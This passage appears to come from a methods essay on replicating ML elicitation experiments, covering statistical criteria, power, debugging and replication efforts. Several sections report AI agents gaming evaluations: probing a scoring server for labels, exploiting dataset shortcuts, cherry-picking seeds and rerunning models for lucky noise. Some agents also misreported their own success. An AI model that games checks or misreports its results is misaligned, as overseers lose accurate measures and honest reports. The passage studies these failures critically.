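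Of the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied, the strictest was whether the new interval contains the original estimate, and it produced the 28.6%. This criterion ignores the error in the original estimate and counts a larger effect as a failure too. It is also easier to meet with a smaller, less precise experiment. If the second experiment had used 50 questions instead of 1,000, its interval would have run from about −2 to 34 points. The result would then count as replicated because the interval includes the original 30, even though it also includes zero.

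A prediction interval is fairer because it allows for the uncertainty in both experiments. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* uses a closely related test, which counts a replication as a failure if its effect differs significantly from the original. But a small enough experiment can still pass because its estimate is imprecise.

Raw gains are also hard to compare across base models because the gap between baseline and ceiling can differ. The second model's ceiling is only 18 points above its baseline, so to gain 30 points the method would have to score 92%, far above what golden labels achieve. No plausible method could have met the interval criterion on this model. Criteria that penalise shrinkage, such as the one in *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020), have the same problem. The new gain is 16/30, or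 0.53, of the original, and most of that shrinkage comes from the smaller gap.

Gap recovered corrects for the room available, which is why it hardly moves. But it hides the fact that someone using the method on the second model would get about half as many extra correct answers. The 0.89 is also less certain than it looks, because its standard error is about 0.10. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.70 to 1.08, so a replicator who requires 0.8 should say beforehand whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach it. (Scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower.)

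The right criterion depends on the claim. Gap recovered is the natural measure if the claim is that a method does as well as golden labels, but the raw gain matters more if the claim is that the method is worth using. Combining two criteria can cover the weaknesses of each. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, for example, requires both statistical significance and overlapping intervals. For elicitation, a sensible pair would be a significant gain in the same direction as the original and a minimum level of gap recovered, with all three underlying scores published.

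### When the gap is too narrow

Gap recovered stops being useful when the baseline and ceiling are close together, as on the author-gender task, where the ICM follow-up found a gap of only about 3 points.

Take a true baseline of 77%, a method score of 79% and a ceiling of 80%. The true gap recovered is 2/3, or 0.67. Suppose each measured score has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is about what 1,000 questions give at this accuracy. The standard error of the gap itself is then

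√(1.3² + 1.3²) = 1.8 points

on a gap of 3. If the baseline comes out one standard error too high and the ceiling one too low, they are 78.3% and 78.7%, and gap recovered is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If the errors go the other way, it is 3.3/5.6, or 0.59.

If the three errors are independent and normally distributed, the measured gap recovered will be above 1 about 27% of the time and below 0 about 14% of the time. In about one experiment in twenty, the measured ceiling will be below the measured baseline. We would therefore learn almost nothing from a difference between 0.9 on one model and 0.4 on another.

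A replicator can avoid this by setting a minimum gap in her plan, for instance five times the gap's standard error, which is about 9 points here. For any dataset with a smaller gap, she should report the scores in points and not use gap recovered to decide whether the result replicated.

### How many questions and seeds a null result needs

A null result is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected an effect worth caring about. A rough formula for comparing two averages is

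number needed for each = 16 × variance / (difference to detect)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a yes-or-no score near 70%, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

| Smallest gain to detect | Test questions for each score |
|---|---|
| 16 points | 130 |
| 10 points | 340 |
| 5 points | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 8,400 |

Testing both versions on the same questions and comparing them item by item usually reduces the number of questions needed. If exactly one of the two versions is correct on 20% of the questions, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 3,900 questions instead of 8,400.

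The same formula works for seeds, with the variance between training runs in place of the variance between questions. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 16 runs of each version. For a gain of 5 points, the formula gives three runs of each, but in practice the replicator needs a few more, because they have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. Extra test questions can't replace extra seeds, because they don't measure how much training runs vary.

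A replicator should plan for the smallest gain that would still matter, rather than one as large as the original, because replications tend to find smaller effects. In the experiments that Tyner and colleagues collected, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Detecting a gain of 30 points takes fewer than 40 questions, but with 37 questions a replicator would miss a real gain of 10 points about 85% of the time.

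### A replication with its criteria fixed in advance

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when RLVR rewards wrong programs. RLVR on coding tasks usually rewards a program for passing a set of tests. The MBPP benchmark has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two ways on the same 250 tasks, with five seeds each, rewarding one version on the original tests and the other on the extra ones. Everything else was the same. Zhang mainly wanted to know whether the weaker tests would lower the model's performance on new tasks, and decided beforehand to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as negligible.

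The model trained on the weaker tests ended 0.20 points behind, and the upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points. This null result is useful because it rules out the loss that Zhang had defined as important, but it doesn't show that there is no loss. Zhang estimates that the design can't reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Zhang then repeated the experiment on two more models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Before collecting data from either, Zhang registered three criteria and specified that the DeepSeek result would determine the outcome. A good result on Llama therefore could not have made up for a failure on DeepSeek.

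The three criteria concern false positives, which are programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. Some of the extra tests are faulty and reject correct code, so at least 10% of the rewarded false positives had to be programs that were actually wrong. A small check before training, based on 16 sampled solutions per task, had to predict which tasks would reward false positives. Tasks that the check marked as leaky also had to have a larger share of false positives in training than tasks it marked as clean.

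| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Rank correlation between the early check and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on leaky tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Loss on new tasks with leaky tests | 1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive, not significant |

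DeepSeek met all three criteria, and Llama showed the same pattern. The loss in the last row was not one of the criteria. Zhang had noticed it in the Qwen data afterwards and labelled it exploratory, and on DeepSeek it changed sign. Without the registered list, a less careful author could have made the reversal the main finding or left it out.

The study's registered plan also went wrong. The first check on the labelling failed because 8 of 24 hand-checked verdicts depended on faults in the test suites. The replacement check also failed, with 6 of 20 verdicts overturned. Zhang published both failures and then classified all 2,821 false positives in the Qwen data. As the rules for excusing a program became more complete, the share counted as genuinely wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Zhang also added a rule that a future check could go ahead only if a calculation showed at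 least an 80% chance of passing if the labelling was sound.

The registered definition of a harmless result included a condition on the trend in false positives during training. Oddly, DeepSeek failed this condition because its false positives decreased. Zhang reported the verdict as "mixed" instead of rewriting the definition, which is a little awkward but much easier to trust.

The replication criteria were not very demanding, though. A model would have passed the 10% floor with only a quarter of Qwen's share of genuinely wrong programs. All three models also used the same tasks and tests, so replicating the result on other models did not check the benchmark itself.

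Having few seeds limits what even a careful plan can establish. With five pairs of runs, the simplest exact test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five pairs favour the same version. With three pairs, the minimum is 1/8. When Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama for 800 steps with three seeds, neither showed growth in the share of rewards going only to wrong programs. This is good evidence of no growth for DeepSeek, but for Llama the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

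### When the results differ

Before looking for a cause, the replicator should check that the difference is larger than chance would produce and that golden labels raise the second model's score. The replicator can then examine large pieces before small ones.

#### Swap the code and the model

Suppose the old code scored high on the old model and the new code scored low on the new one. The first step in finding the cause is to run the new code on the old model and the old code on the new model, which completes the four combinations of code and model.

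| New code, old model | Old code, new model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The models differ |
| Low | High | The codebases differ |
| High | High | Something in the new code suits only the old model |
| Low | Low | The effect needs both the old code and the old model, or there are two separate causes |

A prompt format copied from the old model could produce the third pattern. The fourth might come from a bug in the old code that affects only the old model, such as a tokenization problem.

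The second pattern shows that the code matters, but a swap alone can't show which version is wrong. The new code may have a bug that stops the method from working, or the old code may have a leak that makes it score well on any model. The earlier three-hypothesis calculation gives the odds for single runs.

#### Exchange the intermediate outputs

Most elicitation methods work in stages, such as label search, training and scoring in ICM. Saving the labels from both codebases lets the replicator test each stage separately on the same model and training questions.

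Suppose the old code scores 90% and the new code 66%. The replicator can train with the new code on the old code's labels. If the score rises to 89%, the new training and scoring code works, and the difference comes from the search or the data that went into it. If the score stays near 66%, the problem is in training or scoring. The replicator should also train with the old code on the new labels, in case more than one stage has a problem.

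The old search could produce excellent labels and still be wrong, because it might have had access to the golden labels. Using its labels in the new code would then carry the leak over. So once she has found the stage, she has to check where its information comes from, for example by shuffling the golden labels as described earlier.

#### Change one component at a time

Within a stage, she can replace one component of the working version with its counterpart from the other codebase and see whether the score drops. With eight components in sequence, she can find the cause in three runs instead of up to eight by replacing half of them at once, then halving the remaining candidates with each run. This assumes a single cause. If there may be two, she should repair them separately and then together, as Limozin and colleagues did with their two bugs.

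Each comparison needs enough seeds to distinguish the change from noise. Larger differences need fewer seeds, so it makes sense to start with the dataset where the difference is largest. The most convincing evidence comes from fixing a suspected fault in a component and then restoring it. If the two scores come together and then separate again, that fault is probably the cause.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

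In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published a case where several components changed at once. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak-to-strong training problem. The agents had to improve Qwen3-4B-Base using labels from a much weaker model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the weak teacher's score as the baseline for the gap recovered.

The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code. A separate server scored their predictions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they reached 0.97 on a chat-preference dataset, compared with 0.23 for the researchers, who tuned four earlier methods.

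The comparison somewhat overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the 0.97 is the best of many attempts on one test set. The researchers acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, used for choosing between methods.

#### The shortcuts

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the maths task, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct, the most common answer to each problem was usually right. One agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models to hide differences in style. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and which groups tended to be correct. Agents also got the answers directly by writing tests for the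 programs and running them.

The agents also learned labels from the scoring server, although the researchers had removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could change its prediction for only one question and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Another trick was to train with many seeds, keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next generation.

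Limiting the number of submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the news page about the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

The researchers had kept separate test questions from different sources or difficulty levels to expose dataset shortcuts. On maths and coding, the shortcuts worked on those questions too, so a test on harder questions would not have exposed them. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

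#### Transfer to maths and code

The researchers applied two methods from the chat dataset to maths and coding, retuning only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result on code. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code.

This is fairly good evidence that the best method had learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset, since luck on the chat questions couldn't carry over to maths. A plausible cause of the second method's failure is that it relied on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

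#### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

As mentioned earlier, one method gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4, within the noise, when the researchers used production data and infrastructure.

The two accounts disagree about which method was tested on Sonnet 4. The news page describes it as the agents' most effective method. The technical post calls it one of their top ideas and identifies it as "EM posterior", which had recovered 0.78 on the original chat dataset. The technical post is more likely to be right, since it names the method and explains why it performed poorly. The method that reached 0.97 was therefore probably never tested on Sonnet 4.

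EM posterior first has the untrained strong model choose between two replies, using several prompts and both orders. It uses the strength of the model's preference to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong, trains the strong model on the corrected labels, and repeats the estimate with the trained model. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they asked for a single-letter answer without letting the model reason first.

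That explanation is reasonable but untested. Starting from the experiment that worked, three runs could help separate the effects of the model, the data and the infrastructure:

- Qwen on the production dataset, with the research code
- Sonnet 4 on the original chat dataset, with the research code
- Qwen on the original chat dataset, with the production system

If the gain disappeared in only one of these three runs, the change made in that run would be the most likely cause. If the gain appeared in all three, the failure would have to come from some combination of the changes. A fourth run that lets Sonnet 4 reason before it chooses would test the researchers' explanation.

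The half-point gain is also hard to interpret because neither account gives a ceiling, which here is the gain from using golden labels. The method recovered half the gap if golden labels would have added one point, but only a twentieth if they would have added ten.

### A later study where the methods did transfer

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported much better transfer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents worked on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

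This doesn't contradict the April result. The August test changed the model but kept the benchmarks, and the larger models were still fairly small. The agents also had different goals, which were to correct behaviour directly in August and to get more out of weak labels in April.

The August agents' search may also have helped, because they had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once and the score would collapse if any one of them failed to improve. The April agents had optimised gap recovered on one chat dataset. When Chen and colleagues let a team optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark, but −12% and 2% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks.

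Each of the best methods was the highest-scoring of roughly 150, so its score is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose which method to test further by comparing the leading ones on the unseen benchmark, so the chosen method's original score there is biased too. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in most audits with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. This is better evidence because the researchers did not use Petri to choose which method to test further.

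The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The weakest part of the August study is its claim that the methods largely preserve the models' general abilities. The researchers tested this with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark and rejected a method only if its confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's. With that few questions, the test can detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods passed, even though each lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

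If the true effect were zero and the runs were independent, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. Some runs started from the same model, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as noise. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse, not as showing that abilities are unchanged.

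## How machine learning research organises replication

No rule requires anyone to repeat a machine learning experiment. Replications mostly happen because a coauthor is worried, as in the ICM case, or because someone tries to build on a result and notices something odd. Conferences have tried to encourage replications since 2018, and in 2026 people began using AI agents to attempt thousands of them.

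### Checks before publication

A coauthor can repeat the work or review the code before anyone else sees the result, but peer reviewers seldom have time for either. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that conference reviewers get a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received over 27,000 submissions that year, so qualified reviewers are also scarce.

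Conferences rely partly on checklists, in which authors state, for example, whether they have released their code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues report in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that hardly anyone verifies the answers. They had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

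The agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper with code. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper describes and what the code does. Eleven researchers checked 120 of them and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. Someone who writes new code from the text of such a paper will often run a slightly different experiment.

### Challenges and certificates

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the challenge grew. University courses built their teaching around it, and the journal ReScience published the early reports. In 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal with open peer review. It held its own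 conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

The 2025 call from the ML Reproducibility Challenge required studies to be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) first, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* keeps that rule for 2026. A committee then briefly checks that each study fits the track. Authors present their work at the conference in Sydney in December, but the papers aren't included in the NeurIPS proceedings.

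The 2026 call is open to confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, but only of claims published in top conferences and journals since 2025. A replication of a result that exists only as a preprint, as many elicitation results do at first, would apparently not qualify.

TMLR also awards a reproducibility certification to studies of this kind. ACM puts its badges on the original paper, but TMLR certifies the replication, so readers of the original may never learn that anyone tried to replicate it.

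Some smaller venues ask for more specific tests. For its 2026 challenge, the BlackboxNLP workshop asks participants to compare published results with random and trivial baselines, try other datasets, and remove components to see which ones matter. The ICM follow-up did much the same. The European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) also has a reproducibility track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* uses "replicability" for a different team with the same set-up and "reproducibility" for a different team with a different set-up, the reverse of ACM's current definitions.

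### The proposal for a refutations track

Some criticism doesn't fit a reproducibility challenge, because a result can be reproducible while the paper's explanation of it is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track and link each critique to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether the critique is rigorous, constructive and about something central, and how much it changes the field's understanding. The criticised authors would take part in the review.

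Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the existing channels for correcting published papers fail. Large conferences generally can't attach a correction to a paper or make its authors withdraw it. ICLR allows public comments, but few people see them. One researcher found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but he never documented this outside Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, since few people have studied what happens to critiques.

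A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a group who reported that a defence against adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a model) did not work. The group later found errors in their experiments and had to revise the claim. Letting the original authors respond during review would help catch such mistakes, but it would also give them a chance to obstruct a correct critique.

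Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS position paper track in 2025, but no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted it by October 2026. The MLRC track comes closest, but it requires papers to focus mainly on reproducibility. It might accept a study that reproduces a result and then disputes its meaning, but probably not a purely theoretical rebuttal.

### The dispute over "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF"

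The ICLR 2025 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became the subject of a long dispute outside these channels. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against a reward model that imitates human judgements. The paper reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people without making their answers more accurate. It attracted attention because it claimed that this happened unintentionally, under standard training practices. Its first author, Jiaxin Wen, was later also first author of the ICM paper.

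Three researchers who wanted to build on the work first reran the original code. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, they reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. This made the researchers suspicious, so they read the code closely.

The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could take 4,096. GPT-4o judged that most of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. The model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training mainly rewarded convincing arguments. According to the critics, the paper mentioned neither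 restriction.

The critics then gave the full story to both models. To do this, they had to switch to a language model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together.

The replicators concluded that the missing text had caused the whole effect, but their control doesn't quite support this. In the control, they kept the new model and prompt but shortened the stories again. Accuracy was much lower, yet it still did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt must have contributed. They also tested only one of the paper's three set-ups and did not repeat its study with human judges. Each run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and they could do only one at a time.

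The original authors replied that popular reinforcement-learning software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long document. They stood by their claim but accepted that where unintended deception begins is debatable. The critics objected that judges in the earlier research cited to support this design had other ways to check an argument.

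The critics sent Wen their first results late in one year and more the following June. They then published on a forum without formal peer review, more than six months after first contact. A reimplementation from the paper's text might have exposed the problem sooner, because someone who had never read the code would probably have tried to supply the whole story.

### What discourages replication

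Computing cost is a common obstacle. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to replicate 30 highly cited studies but had to drop eight because they could not realistically get the data or hardware.

SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. The median complete attempt cost about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report.

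Access to the models is a separate problem that money may not solve, since outsiders can't train closed base models such as the one behind Claude 3.5 Haiku. Huxiu reports that some of the ICML papers depended on public models that were no longer available.

Replicators also get little credit. NeurIPS acknowledges that the field rewards novelty, and a replication usually offers no new method or record score. Successful replications probably get the least credit, because a refutations track would favour critiques that change what people believe, and a confirmation rarely does. If failed replications are easier to publish than successful ones, readers will also think the literature is less reliable than it is.

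### A coauthor or an outsider

A coauthor can use a closed model and finish the replication before publication, when a mistake is still easy to correct. In the earlier calculation, a coauthor's failure to replicate the result also counted more heavily against it than a stranger's.

A coauthor who writes new code for a replication benefits if the result is real and probably shares the team's assumptions. The team behind the RLHF paper defended the shortened stories even after outsiders objected. A coauthor writing new code might well have shortened them too, in which case the result would have replicated. Readers also depend on what the team decides to publish, and the ICM team did not publish the replication's scores.

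An outsider is more likely than the original team to question the set-up, and has less reason to protect the result. But an outsider may misunderstand the method, lack the computing power to test it properly, or prefer a refutation because it attracts more attention. The critics of the RLHF paper changed the model, prompt and story length together, so they needed an extra control run to find that story length was only part of the explanation.

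Many replicators fall between these two categories, such as Shrivastava and colleagues in the ICM follow-up. Their ties to the original team made it easier to check details and evidently didn't soften their criticism.

A surprising elicitation result is probably best replicated twice, by a coauthor before publication and by an outsider afterwards. The coauthor can make the outsider's work much easier by publishing her scores, datasets and a list of everything her codebase shared with the original.

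### How often replications succeed

In the classic study, reported in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 of them (64%). In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce, within a set tolerance, one published number from the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim.

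The best of four agents reproduced 15% of the 33 papers whose authors had released no code. Where the authors had released code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 41%.

Two larger efforts tried to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. SAI completed attempts on 105 of the 168 papers chosen for talks. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, ran an open challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports the results, which an automated judge assessed.

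| Attempt | Papers | Standard for success | Papers that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff, without authors' code | 255 | Paper reproduced | 64% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, no code released | 33 | One chosen number within tolerance | 15% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, code, data and weights released | 34 | One chosen number within tolerance | 41% |
| SAI | 105 | More than 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
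| ICML 2026 challenge | 2,226 | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |

These rates measure different things. In the ICML challenge, 51% of papers had at least one verified claim, so the same exercise could give a headline rate of 12% or 51%. Raff's percentage came from a sustained human effort, while Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. No person tried the same papers for comparison. The drop from 64% to 15% therefore doesn't show that papers have become less reproducible.

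Released code seems to help even when it is untidy. Gundersen and colleagues found that poor documentation, missing parts or a lack of version control made no difference to whether a replication succeeded, as long as the code had been shared. Good documentation of the data was associated with success. Replicators who want separate code therefore face a trade-off, because using the released code makes success more likely but the replication less independent.

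### AI agents as replicators

The best evidence that agents can write a separate codebase comes from social science. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 papers that other researchers had already classed as fully reproducible. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper or the original code. The agents wrote Python, while the original code was mostly in Stata or R.

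The three best agents produced estimates with the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. Guessing would get about half the signs right. Hiding the original results mattered, because agents that could see them in early trials often copied them. These rates are for papers with available data and code known to work, so they would probably be lower for a random sample.

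Machine learning experiments are harder to repeat, since an agent often has to train a model as well as analyse data. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. More computing time would not have fixed this, because failed runs used on average only 29% of their budget. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tended to check a component against a published figure before using much computing time.

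The agents' own reports sometimes overstated and sometimes understated their success. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but a separate model that examined the logs judged only 10 of its runs successful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, while the same examiner judged 27 successful. Three people also graded the runs and mostly agreed with the examiner.

An agent's success in replicating a result is stronger evidence than its failure. Suppose a result has a 67% chance of being real, and an agent reproduces 15% of real results and 2% of false ones. A success raises the chance that the result is real to 94%, while a failure lowers it only to 63%.

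Claimed refutations also need checking. Organisers and participants in the ICML challenge found real problems, including a faulty theorem and a loss function that differed from the one in the paper, but later review disproved some other claimed falsifications. In *Falsification logbook*, one participant marked six of a paper's claims as false by recalculating figures from the paper's tables, without running a model. One reported drop of 45% should have been about 35%. Such errors are worth correcting, but finding them doesn't test whether the experiment would give the same results again.

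#### Whether several agents count as several replicators

Two runs of the same agent can differ considerably. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ran a coding agent twelve times across four papers. The agent matched all 158 targets it recorded, but the runs divided the papers into different targets and varied in how close they came to the published numbers. The agent also set those targets itself, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

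Random differences between runs don't make them independent. Suppose a paper omits a detail and an agent guesses it wrongly 30% of the time. If each run guesses independently, all three of three runs will be wrong only 2.7% of the time. But if the model always chooses the wrong option for that paper, all three will be wrong, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

In the ICML challenge, several teams could attempt the same paper, and different teams reported conflicting results for 242 papers. These conflicts show that the teams weren't simply copying one another, but conflicts can also arise when teams test different parts of a claim. When teams agree, readers need to know which models they used before counting their results as separate replications. Using agents from different developers is better than using agents from the same one, although the studies of correlated errors described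 earlier suggest that they will still share some mistakes.

Agents may also have seen the original code in training. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Salunkhe and colleagues warn that this could have inflated agents' success rates for papers with released code. They removed identifying details from the code and data and asked agents to name the paper. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of papers. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of its success, but a model could still reproduce familiar code without knowing which paper it came from.

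Shared models can affect the judging too. Kohler and colleagues attribute most errors to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers rather than to the agents. But GPT-5.4, the model behind their best agent, also made the initial diagnosis. If it misread a paper during replication, it might misread it the same way during the diagnosis and wrongly attribute the error to the paper.

Some teams already divide these roles between models. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of immunology software to a different machine-learning library. Across the report's eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. An agent can write the second codebase for an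 elicitation experiment, but a person still needs to check that both codebases test the right claim.
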